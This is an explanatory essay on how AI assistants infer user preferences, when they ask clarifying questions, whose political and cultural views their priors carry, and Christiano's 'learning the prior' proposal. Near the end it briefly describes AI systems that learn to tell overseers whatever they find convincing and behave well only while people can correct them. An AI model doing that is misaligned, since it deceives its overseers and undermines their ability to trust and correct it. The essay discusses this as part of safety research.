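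In 24 test cases that He and Yu wrote by hand, the check blocked all 19 unsafe claims and let through all five supported ones. A simpler rule based only on source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsafe claims. These cases show that the program follows its own rules. They do not involve a live language model, which would first have to identify every claim in an ordinary paragraph and give each new item the right role.

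Without a separate check, labeling a memory as unverified helps only if the model acts on the label. In one of Kwon's tests, models approved or refused expenses using a remembered budget that was too high. Marking the budget as unverified reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong decisions from 67% to 6%, but left GPT-4o mini's at 66%. Telling models outright not to trust a memory nearly eliminated wrong decisions, but in a related test it also made them refuse to decide when the memory was correct.

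Keeping the user's original tentative wording worked better than adding a label, although most models treated a statement containing "reportedly" like a plain statement. Models made correct decisions again when they had a second, reliable source to check the memory against. For a preference, that source is usually the user, and recording which items are guesses would at least let the assistant ask about them.

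## How far evidence from the user corrects the first guess

An assistant can learn about a user by asking questions or by watching what they choose. Either way, Bayes' rule determines how far each answer or choice should move the assistant's first guess. A good learner keeps several hypotheses about the user, each with a weight, and the weights after one choice become the prior for the next.

Suppose an assistant watches a user choose twice from three flights:

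| Round | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C | User picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 h 15 min, 2 stops, $100 | 4 h 24 min, no stops, $750 | 7 h 13 min, 1 stop, $370 | B |
| 2 | 5 h 20 min, 1 stop, $290 | 10 h 45 min, 2 stops, $150 | 5 h 5 min, 1 stop, $370 | C |

Four hypotheses start with equal weight: the user cares only about a low price, a short flight, few stops, or a high price. The first choice rules out the low-price hypothesis and raises the other three to one third each. In the second round, a user who wants a short flight or a high price would pick C. One who cares only about stops would have no preference between A and C and pick C half the time. Choosing C therefore changes the weights to 40% for a short flight, 40% for a high price and 20% for few stops.

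The fastest flight was also the most expensive both times, so these choices don't show whether the user wants speed or prefers expensive tickets. Hardly anyone wants to pay more for its own sake, so a learner whose prior reflects this will infer a preference for speed and almost always be right.

### Five rounds of flights

The flight example comes from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), in which language models did a longer version of this task with departure time as a fourth feature. Each simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the user with zero weight on every feature leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. After each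 round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without giving it feedback.

The Bayesian Assistant, an ideal learner, served as a benchmark for the models. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely, discards those whose preferences conflict with a choice, and bases its recommendation on the average weights of the rest. People also played the assistant for a sample of 48 users. Random guessing would score 33%.

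| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |

Llama 3 70B improved more than people did, but most of the models learned little after the first round. Thirty rounds did not help Gemma 2 9B. Its base model did no better, so fine-tuning probably did not cause the weakness. The study did not include models trained to reason at length before answering, and current assistants may do better.

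Models can update well on simpler problems. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models shown the results of biased coin flips broadly followed Bayes' rule, and that most of their errors came from poor priors. Inferring preferences from flight choices is harder because each choice reflects four preferences at once, while a coin has only one unknown quantity and every flip is direct evidence about it.

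Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), two of the flight study's researchers, write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The effect was measurable in Gemma 2 9B, whose final accuracy fell by about ten percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's preferences and the model's prior.

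When 500 people chose flights for themselves, the untrained models did well from the start but then failed to improve. They did well because most of these people preferred cheaper flights, which matched the models' first guess. Gemma scored about 60% on simulated users with preferences that real people had reported, compared with 37% on simulated users covering the full range of preferences. A company that measured only average satisfaction might mistake an assistant that gives everyone the popular answer for one that adapts to each traveller.

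### Training on an ideal learner's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each possible user. In one version, which they call oracle teaching, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, Bayesian teaching, it recommended whatever the Bayesian Assistant would have, which was often wrong in the early rounds. They tested the fine-tuned models on flights, on hotels with four features of their own, and on shopping for real products with written descriptions.

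| Task | Model | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
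| Shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The Bayesian Assistant is a better teacher than the oracle, even though it makes mistakes and the oracle is always right. A likely reason is that the right answer in the first round depends on preferences the assistant has had no chance to observe, so no rule the model could learn would produce it. The Bayesian Assistant's guess always follows from the choices so far. Mistakes alone do not help. When the researchers replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45% accuracy.

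When a Bayesian Assistant taught Gemma, the assistant's prior mattered less than how it updated. Gemma scored 71% when the assistant started with Gemma's original prior and 66% when it started with the opposite prior. Both scores are below the 76% Gemma reached when the assistant started with no favourites, but far above its score before this training.

The shopping results are the most useful in practice, because nobody can list all the preferences a shopper might have and compute an exact answer. Training directly on shopping still worked better, at 81% to 84%. All three tasks also have the same format, in which the user reveals the correct choice after every recommendation, and few real users do that.

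### Forming a belief and acting on it

One of Qiu's side experiments suggests that untrained Gemma had trouble applying preferences, not just inferring them. When the researchers told it in words what the Bayesian Assistant had concluded about the user, its recommendations were still only 38% accurate.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. They compared the original Gemma 2 9B with the versions from oracle and Bayesian teaching on how often each made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant. The Bayesian version did so 84% of the time and the oracle version 69%, while the original was near chance.

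They then trained linear probes to read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal state. They scored these beliefs by their divergence from the Bayesian Assistant's, so lower is better. A probe with no information about the user would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. After four rounds, the Bayesian version scored 0.25 and the oracle version 0.40. Both models had therefore learned something about the user, but the Bayesian version had learned more.

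To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers blended each model's internal state with the average state from 500 cases in which the user had, for example, a strong liking for low prices. A model that acts on its beliefs should then change its recommendation when the Bayesian Assistant would, and otherwise keep it. The Bayesian version did this 77% of the time, with the two kinds of case weighted equally, and the oracle version 52%, close to chance. When the researchers put the Bayesian version's beliefs into the oracle version, its score rose only to 61%.

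In another test, they bypassed the models' own decisions. They took the beliefs that the probes had read and computed each flight's expected value,

expected value = sum over possible preferences of (probability of the preference × value of the flight under it).

Choosing the flight with the highest expected value raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian version and from 69% to 78% for the oracle version. The oracle version's recommendations did not reflect all the information about the user in its internal state. The Bayesian version's remaining errors came mostly from imperfect beliefs.

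Tsvilodub and colleagues studied only one highly structured task. Linear probes may also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. The layers for the intervention were chosen to suit the Bayesian version, so the oracle version may use its beliefs in ways the test could not detect. Two smaller models from other families showed a similar pattern.

Even the Bayesian version was overconfident, giving its chosen flight an average probability of 74%, compared with 46% for the Bayesian Assistant. This matters when an assistant could ask the user a question first, because a system that treats a guess as nearly certain has little reason to check it.

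### Finding preferences by asking

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could discover hidden preferences in conversation. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all much less capable than today's models. In one task, the models played Twenty Questions. In the other two, they could ask a simulated user up to ten questions to learn its preferences before giving advice or summarising a text. GPT-4o played the user, who answered truthfully but volunteered nothing, and also judged whether each model's answer satisfied every preference.

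The paper reports success rates of 32% to 98%, with an even wider range across individual combinations of model and topic. With three hidden preferences, the models succeeded 87% to 93% of the time on medical care but only 17% to 50% on shopping. Medical conversations averaged about two to five turns, and shopping conversations averaged between seven and nine, with each failure counted as ten turns.

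The order of questions affected how quickly the models learned a user's preferences. One user who wanted restaurants in Mumbai avoided spicy food. GPT-4o mini learned this in three questions, asking about cuisine, then formality, then dietary restrictions. Qwen followed up on the user's interest in Indian food with questions about regions, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

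These success rates are probably too high. The model wrote a new answer after every question, and the conversation ended as soon as one passed, so it had up to ten attempts. A generic answer can also satisfy a common preference by luck. The judge was imperfect too. Three other models reviewed its work and found that it had followed its instructions in 74% of conversations.

The most common errors came after a model had found a preference, when it contradicted the preference later in the conversation or applied it only partly in the final answer. The flights showed the same gap between having information and using it. More recent models still miss a lot. In a simulated shopping test, *Beyond expert users* (2026) found that no model recovered more than 54% of what the user wanted, and that a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm things they had already clearly stated.

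### Whether assistants ask or assume

The benchmark required its models to ask questions, but models without that requirement have usually just answered. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised ambiguity, often in 60% to 80% of the ambiguous cases. When given only the questions, none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time.

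Part of that recognition may come from a general tendency to call questions ambiguous, since the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The newest models tested were from the GPT-4.1 generation, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that assistants are now beginning to ask questions before they recommend. The paper also raises the possibility that being asked makes people feel better understood and so more willing to rely on the answer. If so, user satisfaction would be a poor measure of whether the assistant's questions helped.

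*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when research agents, newer systems that search the web and write long reports, make assumptions about a request. The study covered how three junior researchers revised their requests after seeing an agent's first answer. In 176 cases, the revised request added something, most often the scope of the question, the correct technical term, or what they wanted from the answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents, including one built on GPT-5.4.

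Leaving even one key detail, such as the scope, out of a request significantly reduced how well the reports met the user's original need. The agents often failed to notice the omission, and when they did notice, they often carried on without asking. They drew their search terms less from the user's words and more from what the models had learned in training. Their citations still supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the sources would not have discovered that a report answered a different question.

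Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask more either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. They propose rewarding the model for a question by how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer, with a separate reward for asking only when the request is ambiguous.

Omissions are also informative. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people often leave out what seems obvious to them. An assistant that shares a user's sense of the obvious can fill those gaps correctly without asking. If the user comes from a different background, the assistant is most likely to go wrong on the points the user saw no need to mention.

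### How an informed prior saves questions

A learner that can ask only a few questions should ask about whatever its prior is weakest on. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) develops a method for doing this with robots. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee near a laptop, a person and an apple. They carefully keep the cup away from the laptop but give little thought to how close it comes to the person. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features such as the cup's distance from the laptop, like the reward in the two-weight example.

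From the demonstrations, the robot works out which features the person taught well and which they neglected. A language model reads the task description and estimates which features are irrelevant. The robot then builds a prior over reward functions with three parts:

- For the laptop, it keeps the weight it learned from the demonstrations.
- For the distance to the person, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
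- For the apple, it assumes a weight close to zero.

Next, it shows the person two movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Because its only uncertainty is about the distance to the person, it tends to pick movements that differ in that distance.

In simulations, this method produced on average 13% more reward after five questions, and 11% more after ten, than the standard method, which keeps everything the demonstrations seemed to teach. The largest advantage was 31%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features. A version that only set irrelevant features to zero did better than the standard method but worse than the full one, so much of the gain came from reducing the robot's confidence in things it had learned badly.

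In a study with 12 people, the informed prior improved what the robot learned, as did telling people which feature it was unsure about, and combining the two worked even better. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study does not show how much worse the robot would learn with a wrong list.

In the simulations, one kind of wrong first guess put the robot at a disadvantage, which was classing a well-taught feature as neglected. The robot then discarded correct information, and it stayed behind until the user's answers had replaced what it lost.

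The opposite mistake, treating something important as irrelevant, could be worse. As a simplification, suppose each answer is a noisy measurement of a weight whose true value is 1, and the prior says the weight is 0 with a strength equal to λ such measurements. After n answers, the estimate averages n / (n + λ). With λ at 20, ten answers move it only to 0.33. The robot is also unlikely to ask ten times, because it expects to learn only

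½ × log₂(1 + 1/λ) bits

from an answer, which is 0.5 bits when λ is 1 and 0.035 bits when λ is 20. Confidence in a wrong prior therefore slows down learning and also steers questions away from the mistake. In this method, the language model's judgement of what matters decides where that confidence goes.

### What a confident mistake costs

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an assistant has two hypotheses about a user. Each answer the user gives is three times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the false one, and the assistant acts once it is at least 95% sure.

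| Prior probability of the truth | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.01% | 12 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, because zero times anything is zero. Designers can assign a preference zero probability without meaning to. The Bayesian Assistant's 624 traveller types include none who avoids a particular airline. They leave out even someone who likes to leave at midday, because the weight for departure time can only favour earlier or later flights. Such a person's choices would raise the probability assigned to one of the wrong descriptions.

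Treating evidence as infallible also reduces the probability of some preferences to zero. The Bayesian Assistant permanently discards any preference that conflicts with a single choice, so one careless click can rule out the user's true preference. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from 81% to 68% when one of the user's choices was random, and to 42% when three were. People in the flight study chose in line with their own stated preferences only 60% of the time. With that kind of noise, the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses did better than the Bayesian Assistant. A learner can still recover from such errors if it treats a conflicting choice as unlikely rather than impossible.

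An assistant that keeps its first guess may have too strong a prior, or it may not be using the evidence. Either problem could explain why stereotypes persisted after a user stated their identity and why no model withdrew the saved guesses. More questions would eventually overcome a strong prior, but they do little for a model like untrained Gemma, which gained nothing from thirty rounds.

When an assistant does update, how much a confident prior helps depends on how many users it fits. In the table, an assistant that is 90% sure of the majority's preference needs one answer from a user who shares that preference and five from a user who doesn't. An assistant with no initial opinion needs three from either. If nine in ten users share the preference, the confident assistant needs 1.4 answers on average. If only half do, it needs three, so the prior doesn't help. In both cases, users who don't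 share the preference have to answer five questions instead of three.

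## Whose views the priors carry, and who should choose them

If a confident prior lets a model ask fewer questions of the users it fits but makes it ask more of everyone else, it matters whose preferences went into that prior. Many people contribute without intending to. Some wrote the web pages and books in the pretraining corpus, others decided which of those texts to keep, and others wrote example answers or compared pairs of them. Some training data also comes from other companies' models.

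### From the corpus to the annotators

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three models with published training data. They excluded collections of code and mathematics and had two language models classify random samples of the remaining documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
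|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The imbalance is largest in the fine-tuning data, mainly because right-leaning documents are much rarer there. Their share is about a sixth of their share in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, while left-leaning documents keep more than half of theirs. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be even higher, because the researchers' classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones when they tested it on news articles that people had labelled.

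Ceron and colleagues also compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. The stances and answers correlated strongly (0.88), and most base models already showed this pattern. Models may well absorb the balance of opinion in their corpora, but eight issues is a small sample. The stances in the pretraining corpora were also very similar, so the researchers could not test whether a model trained on a different balance of opinion would answer differently.

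Olmo 3's developers filtered the midtraining data more strictly for quality than the main corpus, but this made little difference to the balance. Filtering out a specific subject can have a larger effect, as removing text about AI did in "Alignment Pretraining".

The people who write and judge answers are a much smaller group. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and university-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. For one of its early assistants, Anthropic recruited North Americans who roughly matched the US census. It also wrote a short list of principles, some of them based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

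### Answers borrowed from other models

A developer who trains on another company's outputs adopts some of that company's decisions. Suppose company A trains its assistant to answer 90% of questions about immigration with an even-handed overview, and company B collects those answers for supervised fine-tuning. B's model then moves towards giving overviews 90% of the time too. If B's annotators never compare two answers about immigration, the KL penalty helps to preserve that tendency. Models trained on WildChat probably acquired GPT-3.5's neutrality in this way.

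Preference data can have the same effect. In Olmo 3's preference pairs, the answers labelled better come from a large Qwen model, so whatever Alibaba taught that model about good answers becomes part of the target. Developers also use language models as cheap annotators. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from human annotators in how they ranked principles. A company that replaces its human annotators with one of these models therefore changes whose priorities settle the unclear cases, even if it keeps the same written principles.

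### Comparing models with opinion polls

Knowing where a prior came from does not establish whose opinions the finished model expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups.

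Their similarity score depends on how far probability must move along the scale of options to turn one set of answers into the other:

similarity = 1 − (average distance moved / greatest possible distance).

If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models resembled the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans resemble each other on climate change. Base models came closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's fine-tuned models came closest to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people, a description that partly fits the InstructGPT annotators. AI21's fine-tuned model still resembled the base models, so human feedback does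 not always shift a model's opinions toward those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people.

The scores also complicate the claim that fine-tuning made OpenAI's models liberal. The base model davinci scored 0.774 for liberals and 0.772 for very conservative people. For text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, the scores were 0.721 and 0.661. The fine-tuned model was closer to liberals than to very conservative people, but it was further from both than davinci was. It typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, such as approval of Joe Biden, while liberals disagree with one another. A base model that spreads its probability over several options will look fairly similar to almost any group, so the score reflects how concentrated a model's answers are as well as which way they lean.

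In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, the one with North American annotators. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

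When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

Naming a country in the prompt had a larger effect, but it could produce a caricature. When the researchers asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, whereas about 31% of Russians chose that answer. The amount of RLHF training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The model's Western answers are therefore more likely to come from the mostly English pretraining text than from the annotators, though the study did not vary that text.

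### Current models

Later studies rely less on multiple-choice polls. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans gave their own positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then rated AI answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts, without knowing which model had written each answer. On average, the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, but Grok 4.1's did not. The lean varied by issue, and on a few issues most models' default answers leaned conservative.

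Studies using other methods found similar results. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero because its scores varied widely between scenarios. No model's score moved more than 8.5 points over the four stages of a scenario. According to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), Röttger and colleagues found in 2025 that what models wrote on debated issues was closer to the views of Democrats than of Republicans.

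*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire, but varied the format so that a model that always picked the first option would score near the centre. The larger instruction-tuned models still landed mostly in the left-libertarian quarter. The paper describes this as a tendency in models that engage reliably with the questions and does not conclude that every model has a stable ideology.

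Evidence about other countries is thinner. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) collected 840 answers to personal dilemmas from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini and compared them with survey results from ten countries. On average, the advice was more individualist than the surveyed values, with the largest gap for Nigeria. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the surveyed values. The paper suggests that the models followed a traditional stereotype of Japan rather than what Japanese people now tell surveys. The bias also reversed in dilemmas about authority at work, so "individualist" describes these models only loosely.

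*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models represented different countries, their answers clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, far from the survey results. A model can therefore misrepresent a country by understating its differences from others as well as by exaggerating them.

### How stable the measurements are

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether such tests measure a property of the model. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and varied only the order of the options or whether the model answered with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

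They also had models judge pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Requiring the models to explain their judgments before rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions, but attitudes to hierarchy hardly shifted under any of the changes.

Khan and colleagues re-examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They reproduced a ranking of countries when they forced the model to favour one side, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

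They treat the ranking as a product of the question's format. That is a fair objection to claims about deeply held values, but the forced choice still shows how the model behaves when it has to choose. A system that must allocate something scarce may have no neutral option, and in that case how it breaks ties matters.

Another of Khan and colleagues' findings is weaker than it looks. Even with optimised prompts telling models to answer as people from a given country, the models' answers were about twice as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. But the human data were summarised by country, while each model gave one answer per question. Individual answers normally lie further from national averages than those averages lie from each other, so a real person might fail this test too. Khan and colleagues say their work does not show that such evaluations are fundamentally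 invalid.

The critique most weakens precise claims, such as that a model shares a particular country's values, or that its views on one issue predict its views on another. The liberal lean of most American models on American issues is better supported, because it appears in ratings by people, role-play, free writing and a questionnaire with shuffled formats. Its size depends on the method, though, and Grok's results show that it isn't inevitable. Several methods also support a Western lean on global questions, though its strength varies by country and topic. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that 21 models gave secular and self-expressive answers. None of these studies of finished models can show how much of either lean comes from pretraining.

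### Choosing openly

One response to these findings is to demand neutrality. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. But a prior has to favour something, and even a weight of zero on deference in the two-weight example is an assumption about people. Santurkar and colleagues argue similarly that even refusing to answer expresses an opinion.

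If neutrality is impossible, the developer is choosing a prior even if it doesn't admit it. The best argument for publishing the choice is that outsiders can then criticise it, compare it with the model's behaviour and switch to another developer. Buyl and colleagues draw a comparison with judges, who also have to apply vague principles to new cases. Legal precedents develop slowly and other courts can review them, whereas a model can repeat one annotator's judgement in millions of conversations at once. They want developers to measure and document how annotators use their discretion.

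Publication would still leave a few companies deciding for everyone, however. Buyl and colleagues also warn of "alignment-washing", in which a list of admirable principles creates a false sense that the model follows them. And a developer can publish only the choices it knows about. Nobody at Meta or Google is likely to have decided how a reward model built on their network should rank "freedom" and "love".

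### Giving the choice to the public

People affected by a system's decisions have a claim to help shape those decisions, and neither developers nor annotators represent these people well. The Collective Constitutional AI project acted on this idea by asking members of the public which principles a model should follow. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes pluralistic alignment, a research programme that rejects the assumption that there is one set of human preferences to find. A pluralistic model might present the range of reasonable views, adopt a particular view on request, or vary its answers in proportion to how many people in a population hold each view.

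Sorensen found that current instruction tuning makes models worse at adopting particular views and at matching the spread of opinion in a population. Base models did better at both but followed instructions poorly. A training method built on more than 40 datasets of varied outputs, including human judgements, improved on both problems at once, so a usable assistant doesn't have to lose variety.

Deciding who counts as the public and how to combine their views is difficult. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. A model that matched public opinion exactly would also reproduce its prejudices. If each group has its own prior, someone must decide which groups to use. Sorensen found that grouping people by the values behind their judgements predicted those judgements far better than dividing them into the same number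 of demographic groups. A prior chosen by "older Americans" or "Nigerians" might therefore fit many people in those groups badly.

A consultation also covers only the questions its organisers think to ask. Where the resulting principles conflict or do not apply, someone else decides using their own judgment.

### Leaving the question open

A developer could instead train the model to ask, decline to take a side, or offer several views when it has no evidence about what the user wants. Stray and colleagues provide the best evidence for offering several views. They define a neutral answer by how much people on each side approve of it, so they do not need a neutral starting point. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they pick the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

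Suppose three answers have these approval scores:

| Answer | Supporters of a policy | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the policy | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Presents both cases | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The refusal treats the two sides most equally, but the definition rules it out because both sides prefer the balanced answer, which presents both cases. Of the two remaining answers, the balanced one has the smaller gap between the sides.

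In the real study, GPT 5.4 wrote balanced answers with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. These met the definition more often than any other type of answer. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of the balanced answers was also less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side, so users apparently lose little when a model declines to agree with them.

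These questions divide Americans into two large camps, which the researchers had already identified. On most questions, somebody must decide which views to include, and a model that writes the answer will use its own prior to choose the arguments. Including more views makes an answer longer and may lower one group's approval. An assistant that acts for a user often cannot offer alternatives, since it has to order one dinner or book one flight. It can ask first, but a user who must settle every open detail saves little effort by delegating the task.

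### Replacing the network's prior with human judgement

Whoever chooses a prior, developers still need a way to put it into a network. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed one in *Learning the prior* (2020). When a network learns from one set of data and makes predictions about another, it relies on what Christiano calls a "somewhat strange prior". Depending on the training method, this prior may favour the network with the smallest weights or the one the algorithm finds most easily. Neither network's predictions are close to what a thoughtful person would conclude from the same data.

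Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, gives an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. Every husky in a set of training photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in new photographs are on grass. The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" fit the training set equally well. A person would favour the first rule, but a network might not.

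*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains why Christiano considered this a safety problem, as he argued in a companion essay, *Better priors as a safety problem*. People can check only some of a system's answers, and on those, an accurate system may do no better than one that says whatever its overseers would find convincing. If pleasing overseers is simpler for a network to learn, training will favour it, and the system will keep doing it on questions where nobody can detect the difference. A system with an unrelated goal might likewise predict well only while people can correct it.

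Christiano's remedy is to have people judge the possible explanations. The developer searches for a set of written notes, Z, that maximises

log Prior(Z) + sum over the training examples of log P(label | example, Z).

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the notes, and P is the probability a person would give to the correct label if they trusted the notes. Nobody could make both judgements for billions of examples, so networks learn to imitate them. People then use the best notes to label a random sample of the new cases, and a network learns to imitate those labels for the rest. The network never has to extend a rule from snow to grass, because people have already done so.

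Suppose a person finds the fluffy-dog note 1,000 times more plausible than the white-pixel note, which gives it a lead of ln 1,000, or 6.9. If both notes give the correct labels the same probability, the person's judgement decides between them. Enough evidence can still overrule that judgement. If the white-pixel note gives each correct label a probability of 0.95 and the fluffy-dog note gives it 0.90, each photograph reduces the lead by 0.054, and the white-pixel note moves ahead after 128 photographs.

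Christiano recognised that finding good notes might be much harder than training a network directly. Barnes doubts that text could convey everything a vision model knows about images, let alone how proteins fold. Christiano hoped that notes the size of a library could work if AI systems helped people find and debate the relevant passages. He was less optimistic in later comments on the post, where he wrote that the notes might have to look much like an ordinary network's weights to compete with it, and that the proposal might be "just a reframing of the original problem". Barnes later said on a podcast that they had no version in mind that seemed likely to work.

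Readers also objected that the final step could miss rare disasters. Suppose a network learns from N human answers and then answers 10N similar questions, and each of its answers has a 1 in 10N chance of being disastrous. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a disastrous answer and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that imitation guarantees good answers only on average and that rare failures need a separate solution.

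A related but more modest approach does work on current models. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes training in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to earn a higher reward. Whatever the process learns has to appear in the instructions, where people can read it and object. However, the model that follows those instructions still interprets them using its own prior.

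Even a perfect version of Christiano's method would need people to judge the notes. If two notes fit the data equally well, the result would depend entirely on which one these judges found more plausible, and other judges might choose differently.
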